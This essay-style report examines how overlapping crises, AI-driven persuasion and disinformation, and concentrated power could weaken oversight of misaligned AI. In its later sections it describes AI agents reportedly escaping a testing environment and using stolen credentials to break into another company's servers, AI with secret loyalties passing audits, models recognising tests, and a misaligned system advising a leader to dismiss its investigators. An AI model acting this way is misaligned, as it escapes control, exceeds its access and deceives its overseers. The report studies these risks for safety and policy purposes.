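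Attacks began immediately, and by the next day the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked yet. Banks in Japan still went offline, which shows that an emergency can be disruptive even when the attackers fail.

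Defenders showed signs of strain. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks also had to retract a claim linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Every false alarm takes up the time of people who could be installing repairs. Defenders had to ration even AI labour. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr described "the entire industry throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", tokens being the units in which AI companies bill for use of their models.

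Yet the widespread exploitation that many had expected had not happened as of 26 October, although one laboratory's decoy servers and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries. Attackers succeeded against some decoys, but the researcher who ran them had deliberately made them easy targets.

More serious reports followed within days. In *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, Greig (2026) describes at least six successful attacks that the security company GreyNoise saw. Another company, Dream, said that a Chinese attacker had broken into 24 firewalls, two of which apparently belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Most of those attacks came on 23 and 24 October, only two or three days after the fixes became public. The attacker had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240, so this was a carefully targeted campaign rather than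 the mass break-in that people had feared.

Dream's account includes a small example of compounding. The PHP flaw let the attacker run commands on a firewall but not fully control it. A second flaw, in the Linux operating system, gave the attacker full control. A defender who rated the two flaws separately could have underestimated both.

It is less clear what the month shows about overload. Whittaker credits the secret preparation, which fits the view that organised capacity works, but also says that defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. The same defenders might have fared much worse against two flaws that were easier to exploit. Funding is also a worry, as the PHP Foundation is getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. In polycrisis theory's terms, the stress is still building, although this trigger did limited damage.

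By December, people were asking whether the alarm over PHP2Shell and the other AI-discovered flaws of what some called "Black October" had been excessive, including Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. The other flaws could be more informative than the famous pair. If repairs for them took longer than usual because everyone was working on PHP, that would be the kind of overload that worries Bales, but if they took no longer, the security industry had more slack than it appeared to have.

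### Is "polycrisis" too vague to test?

Critics of the word "polycrisis" say that the world has seen overlapping crises before and managed without a name for them. A more damaging complaint is that a diagram in which inequality, war, disinformation and inflation all have arrows to one another can fit any outcome. Its users can attribute a bad outcome to the problems worsening one another, and a good outcome to some stronger dampening effect.

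Defenders of the concept reply that it requires causal links between crises, not just bad luck. This defense works only if someone can establish those links, and risk maps based on expert surveys often don't show whether one crisis causes another or both have a common cause.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has a related difficulty. It holds that collapse comes after disruption crosses a critical threshold, but the paper leaves setting that threshold to later work. Until someone can estimate it in advance, we can tell whether a society crossed it only by whether the society collapsed. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection about complexity by calling for monitoring and early warning signs, which is a reasonable research programme but doesn't yet make the hypothesis testable.

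The overload claim is easier to test. It predicts that when an emergency arrives, institutions will handle unrelated problems worse, and that the effect will be small when they have slack and large when they are close to their limit. Researchers could look at waiting times for patients without Covid, or at how long companies take to repair an ordinary software flaw during a month like October 2026. The second problem has to be unrelated to the first, because otherwise a shared cause might explain the result. Bales's broader model is harder to test as a whole, but researchers could test its parts separately in a similar way.

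### Could response capacity grow as well?

Because societies learn, a fixed limit of 10 units understates their capacity to respond. Bales accepts that a polycrisis might make people warier of AI takeover, but doubts that this would make up for the lost capacity, and offers no measurements.

Whether a crisis strengthens or weakens a society probably depends on how much time the society has before the next one. After a single emergency, a government can hold an inquiry, hire people and rewrite its plans. If another emergency comes before the inquiry is finished, society has suffered the damage from the first without yet learning from it. The argument that societies learn from crises is therefore strongest when crises are well spaced, and an intelligence explosion would bring them close together.

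The capacity that societies build during a crisis can also cause harm. Kasirzadeh cites research by David Lyon on how surveillance measures introduced during the pandemic sped up the adoption of AI-driven monitoring. A tool that helps trace infections can also help trace protesters, so a government can get better at handling one danger while adding to another.

AI might increase society's capacity to respond far more than any inquiry could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that AI could make disaster forecasting, monitoring and response faster and more accurate. AI could also speed up the search for medical countermeasures and support governments when their human staff are overwhelmed. This is a serious objection to the argument that simultaneous problems could overload society, because if the technology that brings 40 units of trouble in a year also raises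 capacity to 50, society can deal with all of it.

But the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how quickly society can respond. Suppose a government needs 100 days to respond to a new danger, 80 for analysis and drafting and 20 for public consultation and a vote. If AI makes the analysis and drafting ten times faster and the rest still takes 20 days, the whole response takes 28 days, about three and a half times as fast as before. Even faster analysis and drafting could never bring it below 20 days. The government could also shorten the consultation, but it would give up some of the scrutiny that keeps power in check.

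The extra capacity also has to arrive in time. AI companies can release a model to millions of people in a day, while a hospital or a ministry may need years to buy it, trust it and reorganise its work around it. In the example where ten problems arrive in a single year, the society needs four times its normal capacity that year. If AI provides the extra capacity two years later, it can help only with the problems that remain.

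## Could damage to public knowledge weaken control of dangerous technologies?

A government with plenty of money, staff and AI assistance can still fail to control a dangerous technology if people can't agree on the facts. Engineered pathogens, which are deliberately altered viruses or bacteria, are a good example. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to reduce the expertise and money needed to make them.

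### Five steps from a danger to a working rule

Suppose researchers find that new AI tools would let a small team make a virus more dangerous. One possible response is a law that makes companies selling synthetic DNA check their orders and their customers. Five things have to go right before such a law protects anybody:

1. Noticing the danger. Somebody has to pick out the real warning, which is harder if it arrives among hundreds of plausible false alarms.
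2. Agreeing that it is real. A company that would lose sales could pay for a persuasive campaign claiming that the researchers exaggerated.
3. Agreeing on a rule. If half the public blames foreign laboratories and the other half blames local ones, they will want different laws.
4. Verifying compliance. Inspectors need records they can trust. A company could forge its customer checks, or dismiss genuine evidence against it as a forgery.
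5. Enforcing the rule. Courts and allied governments won't punish an offender if they doubt the evidence.

Because the law needs all five steps, a failure at one can waste success at the others, so damage to public knowledge matters most when the other steps are likely to work. To use invented numbers, if each step works 90% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain works about 59% of the time. Halving the chance that people agree on the danger cuts this to about 30%. But if verification works only 10% of the time, the chain works less than 7% of the time, and the same halving lowers that by only about three percentage points.

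The fourth step is already weak in the international control of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but provides no inspectors. MacAskill and Moorhouse think all major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, and that the obstacle is that an agreement is hard to verify and enforce.

The Soviet Union took advantage of this. In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and researchers who mapped the victims found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The false story kept outsiders arguing for 13 years while the Soviet weapons programme continued.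 It was probably not the only obstacle to enforcing the treaty. Countries take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so enforcement might have failed even if everyone had agreed on what happened.

### Four ways for public knowledge to fail

The contaminated meat is an example of false belief, the most familiar failure. False beliefs can last for generations even when they do terrible harm, as the belief in witches did in early modern Europe. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the need to survive has limited how wrong people can be, and that this limit could weaken if people's beliefs had less effect on whether they prospered. People could also use AI to search for ideas that spread well, true or not.

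General distrust leads people to reject true evidence. Someone who knows how easily AI can fake a video may sensibly ignore a real one from inside a laboratory. Distrust is also harder to correct than a false belief, because a distrustful person has no more reason to believe the correction than the original claim.

Experts can also fall behind without anybody lying. If the dangers change every month, a safety committee that meets twice a year will be working from an outdated list. AI advisers could help, but they may disagree with one another, and the committee would then have to choose between arguments it doesn't have time to check.

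Institutions can ignore an important new idea because of inertia, vested interests or wariness of anything an AI argues for. In 2024, human biologists warned the public about mirror bacteria, and other scientists took them seriously. Nobody has yet made these bacteria, which would consist of mirror images of life's normal molecules. Immune systems would have little ability to fight them. If an AI system discovers the next danger that sounds this strange, officials who have learned to discount AI arguments might not listen.

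Slow experts and ignored ideas mainly threaten the first step, noticing. False belief and distrust can do damage at any of the later ones.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best available measurements show how far AI can change political opinions, which matters mostly for the third step, agreeing on a rule. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a political position the researchers had chosen. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their views with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade. They estimated that the most persuasive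 combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

Relying on facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. Models told to do this were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the models that made the most factual claims also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

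Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A group campaigning against a safety rule could therefore use a small model like this instead of a large company's chatbot, and the company's safeguards would not stop it.

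*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI can influence voters' choice of the people who will make and enforce the rules, which bears less directly on control of dangerous technologies. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, participants were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. The effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature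 Asia (2025) cautions that it isn't clear whether the same would happen in a real campaign, because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

Bales's early 2025 claim that AI-generated text was about as persuasive as human writing is now out of date, at least for conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

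The gap did close when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which cut its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce in a few minutes, which a health official would struggle to match in a live argument.

Participants in this study were almost completely unable to detect inaccuracy, which matters for the second step, agreeing that a danger is real. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were also about equally persuasive. These results suggest that members of the public would do badly if they had to judge competing accounts of a laboratory leak from a conversation alone.

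The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. A campaign might get around this by talking to people repeatedly or just before a vote.

Changing opinions may not be enough to change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 people and found that AI could get them to sign real petitions and donate real money. However, they found no evidence that effects on attitudes correlated with effects on behaviour. Researchers therefore can't infer from a ten-point change in opinion alone how much the public would press for a rule.

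None of these experiments shows that a treaty or safety rule would fail. They tested members of the public, rather than laboratory inspectors, on ordinary political issues, candidates and causes, so they provide no direct evidence about noticing a danger, verifying compliance or enforcing a rule. Even on the third step, the evidence is limited, because a few dozen officials may write the rule and its supporters can also use persuasive AI. A more relevant experiment would give biosafety inspectors a mixture of real and forged laboratory records, have AI advocates argue for each side, and count the violations the inspectors missed.

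### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 give some idea of what happens outside experiments. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. They are mainly relevant to the first two steps, because false reports can raise alarm about a nonexistent danger or make people doubt a real one.

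During protests in Bolivia in May, the Russian group released a fake recording of a state water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to issue a denial (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). A fake recording about an escaped virus could similarly take up a health ministry's time, and might make people slower to believe a genuine warning later.

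The group also had a supposed think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of its published material was the employees' own research. This kind of deception would be hard to catch by looking for AI-generated text, because the employees were real people working in good faith.

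The group's operatives said that in another scheme they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. One such event did take place, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

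The Iranian operators used seven false identities to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their social media comments attracted little attention. Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point impact scale, where few campaigns score above 2.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. An official denial shows that a story worried officials, but not how many people believed it. The Russian operatives also took credit in their internal reports for events they hadn't caused, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. OpenAI itself concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had still helped the Iranians, who would have struggled a few years ago to write articles that legitimate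 outlets would publish. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, agrees that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Leaded petrol is a clearer example of disputed facts delaying a safety rule. In the 1920s, workers died while making a lead additive for petrol, and American health officials held a conference on whether it was safe. An expert committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research. For the next few decades, much of that research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. He argued that people had always absorbed some lead and that ordinary exposure was harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that lead levels in people were far above natural levels. The US government began removing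 lead from petrol in the 1970s.

In this case the second step took about half a century. Keeping the question open was enough to delay it, without convincing the public of anything absurd, and the people selling the product had paid for much of the expertise. Agreement about health helped end the delay, but carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution limits.

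Governments can act before a scientific dispute is over, as they did to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers challenged the science for years, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

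The first version of the protocol required countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by only half. It also set up regular scientific reviews and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. As the evidence became stronger, governments agreed to phase the gases out completely. The 1987 agreement was possible before every fact was settled because people who disagreed about how bad the danger was could accept a modest rule that governments could tighten later.

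Governments could treat engineered pathogens similarly, starting with basic checks on DNA orders and revising those checks every few months. This would help when experts can't keep up or when there is disagreement. It would work less well against a hidden laboratory, because a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, while a pathogen can be made in much less space. An intelligence explosion would also leave less time for second attempts. The thirteen years between the chemists' warning and the protocol would be a long time if dangerous new techniques were appearing every month.

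### When the evidence itself is dangerous

In the cases so far, publishing more evidence would have helped. With pathogens, though, the details that would convince a sceptic may also help somebody make a weapon, so governments and companies have a good reason for secrecy. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have access to advanced AI advice, but not to knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

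A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 shows how withholding dangerous information can hinder public debate. Two research teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that journals publish the results without the details that would let others repeat the work. For several months, the public argued about the research while only a small number of people could read it in full.

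Press reports described the modified H5N1 bird flu virus as a likely mass killer. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two research teams, then said that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. This didn't make the work safe, but it was relevant to the danger, and the public had been debating without knowing it. In March 2012, the US government's biosecurity advisers reviewed revised versions of both teams' papers and dropped their earlier recommendation to withhold details. They supported publishing one paper unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Even experts with access to the details disagreed, so publishing everything would not have ended the argument.

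Secrecy can make each of the four failures worse. When facts are withheld, rumours spread and produce false beliefs. People who have to take a warning on trust may come to distrust all warnings, particularly if they suspect the government is hiding its own mistakes, as the Soviet government did after Sverdlovsk. Fewer experts can check the work, so those with access fall further behind, and an important objection may never reach anyone able to act on it. A dangerous discovery could thus lead to secrecy, secrecy to distrust, and distrust to weaker rules and more dangerous discoveries.

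Independent reviewers who can see the secret evidence and publish their conclusions can partly solve this problem. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed worked roughly this way. Outsiders still have to trust the reviewers, so this works best if the reviewers have built a reputation before the emergency.

### Could AI improve public reasoning overall?

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for optimism about AI's effect on public reasoning. An AI can discuss a complicated question for as long as somebody wants. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted about two months. They also expect customers in an open market to prefer honest models, and think AI could help with forecasting and fact-checking.

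The persuasion experiments partly support them. The models were most persuasive when they gave people information, and fact-checking rated 81% of claims across the 2025 British experiments as accurate. There is also little sign yet of the general distrust that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Hackenburg and colleagues note that telling people AI wrote a message has not made it less persuasive. Bales, who takes the danger of disinformation seriously, thinks it plausible that disinformation campaigns had little effect on election results up to early 2025.

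Perhaps the best argument for optimism is that people already get much bad information from one another. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. If the accurate ones replaced campaigners, lobbyists and rumours, the public could end up better informed even if those models still made mistakes.

But true and false claims were about equally persuasive, so honesty gives an AI no automatic advantage in an argument. The result depends on who builds the models that people listen to and what they ask the models to do. Competition might not reward honesty either, because the 0.05 correlation suggests that customers often can't tell which model is honest.

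MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that AI might start to interfere with public reasoning before it can help society govern that interference. On the evidence so far, AI seems more likely than not to make people better informed on the average question. But control of engineered pathogens depends on far fewer judgements, such as whether a health ministry believes a laboratory's warning in the week it arrives, and nobody has yet measured how AI affects those.

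## Could concentrated power undermine oversight of misaligned AI?

Oversight of AI systems also depends on the judgement of a few people, most of whom work for the companies that build the systems. They run the tests, read the results and decide what to tell everyone else. If power over AI became more concentrated, there would be fewer of these people, and each would depend more on whoever was in charge. A misaligned system could then go unnoticed for longer, or someone could notice it but be unable to act.

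### Who can notice, object or refuse

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten people could spot a dangerous flaw in an AI system, and that each has a 20% chance of spotting it and speaking up. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. With only two people, it is 36%.

Now suppose all ten have the same employer, and there is a 50% chance the employer punishes criticism so harshly that nobody speaks. The chance of a warning falls from 89% to 45%. Hiring another ten raises it only to 49%, and no amount of hiring can raise it above 50%, because the same punishment would silence the new people too.

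There is good evidence from outside AI that critics report differently when they depend on the people they assess. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the auditors' readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the auditors' independence may explain only part of the effect.

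*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. A judgement about AI is therefore harder to check than a chimney measurement, which a second inspector can repeat. This probably makes reviewers' dependence on their clients more harmful, since it is hard for anyone to prove that a reviewer was wrong to give a client the benefit of the doubt.

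Critics inside an organisation have more influence if it needs their work. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. A company whose AI systems did most of the research could have let these employees go and renewed the contract.

### Three ways AI could serve a few people

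Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the extreme case in 2025, a coup in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, their summary of the work, concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies would be at risk. They describe three dynamics:

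- Singular loyalty. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robots loyal to the plotters would have gone in.
- Secret loyalties. AI that appears to serve its official users could really serve somebody else. An army might buy such a system without knowing that the head of the company that made it could take control. If the system also helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
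- Exclusive access. A few people might be the only ones able to use the most capable AI. They would have the equivalent of thousands of excellent strategists and hackers, while the courts and legislators trying to restrain them had to rely on older models.

Singular loyalty, exclusive access and secret loyalties would also weaken oversight of misaligned AI. Singular loyalty removes the people who could refuse an order, including an order to stop investigating a fault. With exclusive access, hardly anybody outside the group would have used the system, so few outsiders could notice it behaving strangely. Secret loyalties affect audits in a more complicated way.

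Davidson and his co-authors mostly assume that the AI does what the plotters want, which is a strong assumption. Someone trying to build a perfectly loyal system may get one that only seems loyal, and may have dismissed the people who could have detected the problem.

### Hidden loyalty and hidden misalignment

An auditor searching for a secret loyalty has much the same problem as one searching for accidental misalignment, because in both cases the system may behave well in every test and badly only in a rare, high-stakes situation. If a system has a 10% chance of a hidden fault of either kind, and an audit finds such faults half the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance only to about 5%.

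Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and separately that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. That would weaken the evidence about both accidental and deliberate misalignment.

A company normally wants to find accidental misalignment, so it has reason to help its auditors. But if the chief executive had arranged a secret loyalty, the auditors would depend for their access on the person they were trying to catch. Suppose the chance of a hidden fault was 10%, and the executive weakened the audit so that it would find such a fault only one time in ten. A clean result would then lower that chance only to about 9%. The weakened audit would miss accidental faults as well, so an executive protecting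 a secret loyalty could also unknowingly protect a misaligned system.

A secret loyalty leaves some evidence that accidental misalignment doesn't. Somebody planned it and others may have helped, and any of them could keep records or confess. There is less of this evidence to find as AI does more of the work and the plan needs fewer accomplices.

### Help from willing humans

MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize it alone, because the AI would have willing human help. An AI system acting on its own would need to acquire money, equipment and authority while humans tried to stop it. A president or the head of a large company already has these. People would also obey some of a president's orders out of habit, at least at first. A takeover with human help would therefore require less capable AI, which would be available earlier.

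An early human takeover would also happen when researchers knew less about how to detect misalignment. Plotters would struggle to use humans to monitor their AI, because anyone who knew enough to monitor it would also know enough to expose the plot. Excluding these people to protect the leader would remove many of the human checks on the AI.

After a successful coup, AI might be running the army, communications and much of the civil service. If it turned out to be misaligned, it would already have most of the power it might otherwise need to seize. A less dramatic version could happen without a coup, if an elected government or a dominant company quickly gave AI wide authority and nobody was in a position to object.

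If an AI took over a country in a coup and handed it to the person who had asked for it, that would be real evidence that the AI was loyal to that person. But the evidence would come from only one occasion, and an AI with other aims might also find it useful to obey until it had more authority or until its rulers could no longer manage without it.

Rulers have strong personal reasons to avoid weakening oversight of AI. Dictators often set up rival security services to watch one another, and a ruler could try the same with AI systems from different suppliers. But frightened subordinates also tend to bring dictators good news, and this kind of ruler would have got rid of most of the people able to bring bad news. It is hard to predict which tendency would win, and I would not put much weight on historical dictatorships, since all of them relied on human labour.

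As with other pairs of problems, the link between concentrated power and misaligned AI adds most to total risk when society can survive the first problem. A failed coup, or a company with too much influence over its regulators, could leave humanity's prospects intact but give a misaligned system an opportunity it would not otherwise have had.

### How misaligned AI could concentrate power

Misaligned AI could also help concentrate power. A misaligned system that couldn't take over alone might help an ambitious person gain power. The system would then have an ally with legal authority and reasons to protect it from investigators.

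Fear of misaligned AI could have a similar effect without any plot. After a serious accident, a government might restrict the most capable models to a few trusted people. This would be reasonable and could prevent theft and misuse, but it would also create the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors worry about. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, and democratic countries to share the data centres and chip supply chain between them.

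Third, a misaligned system may give bad advice to a leader who relies on it, such as that the system is safe and that the people calling for an investigation are mistaken. If the leader then dismisses those people, further warnings become less likely.

Together these could form a feedback loop, with weaker oversight allowing more misalignment, and misalignment leading to more concentrated power. Nobody has documented the whole loop. The evidence from 2026 concerns only one part of it, namely what outsiders and employees can find out about a company's AI systems and what happens when they speak up.

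### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded in its August report that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of anything Anthropic had done to make the models safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

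The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest recent case of withheld results affecting a judgement about safety, although the examples did not change the reviewers' overall conclusion that the risk was low.

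Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. METR also criticised the company in May 2026, when it judged that an earlier Anthropic report had not supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR expected the company to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

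These criticisms count against the harshest view of the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline to audit a company. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't remove their supervisors.

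METR's published criticism of Anthropic is better evidence that METR is not timid than that it has authority. Anthropic has allowed the criticism so far, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a review that threatened a major product. The terms have at least improved, since for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

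Anthropic's stated reasons for secrecy complicate the case against concentrated power. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. METR reports that Anthropic described the redactions in November as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If we take this at face value, Anthropic made the redactions because of competition. A company with no rivals wouldn't have that reason to hide evidence, though it would still be concerned about malicious actors and could find other reasons.

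Companies sometimes reveal embarrassing facts without much outside pressure. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed that AI agents had once worked without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the public model.

Outside evaluators would be less independent if a single company dominated AI development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. If one had withdrawn, the evaluators could still have studied the other three. An evaluator of a single dominant developer would have nothing left to evaluate if it lost access, so it might soften its reports to avoid that.

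### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

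OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It gave no further details of what they had done.

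The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for firing him, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight groups, that they had followed the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a leak to the news site The Information, and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies.

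Both accounts could be partly true. Somebody can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, especially if the rule is unclear or has recently changed, and the letter asks for clearer procedures. An outsider would need to see the policies and the messages to judge between the accounts. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals show AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This claim is a little too strong for the Hugging Face incident, since METR published its own report, but it describes the dispute over the dismissals well.

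Korbak and colleagues also fear that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made its remaining employees afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because the remaining employees can't see those grounds either. The effect could matter more than who was right. In the example of ten people who each have a 20% chance of raising the alarm, halving that chance would cut the chance of any warning from 89% to 65%. Nobody has published evidence on whether OpenAI's staff now raise fewer concerns, and the three dismissed employees have an obvious interest in the question.

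The case is weak evidence about the effects of concentration. Any employer can fire a critic, and OpenAI has several strong rivals. If commercial pressure contributed to the dismissals, a company with fewer rivals might have felt less of it. The three were also able to publish their letter, and the national press reported their side. If a single project employed nearly everyone who understood the most advanced systems, a dismissed researcher would have few other places to work, and colleagues would have to consider that before objecting. If a government owned the project, secrecy laws might also prevent researchers from publishing such a letter.

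### Would a careful, dominant developer be safer?

A developer far ahead of its rivals could spend six months testing a model, or abandon one that behaved suspiciously, without losing its lead. It could also pay for more safety research than several struggling competitors could. This is a serious objection to the claim that concentrated power could undermine oversight, and one reason some people want to merge AI projects.

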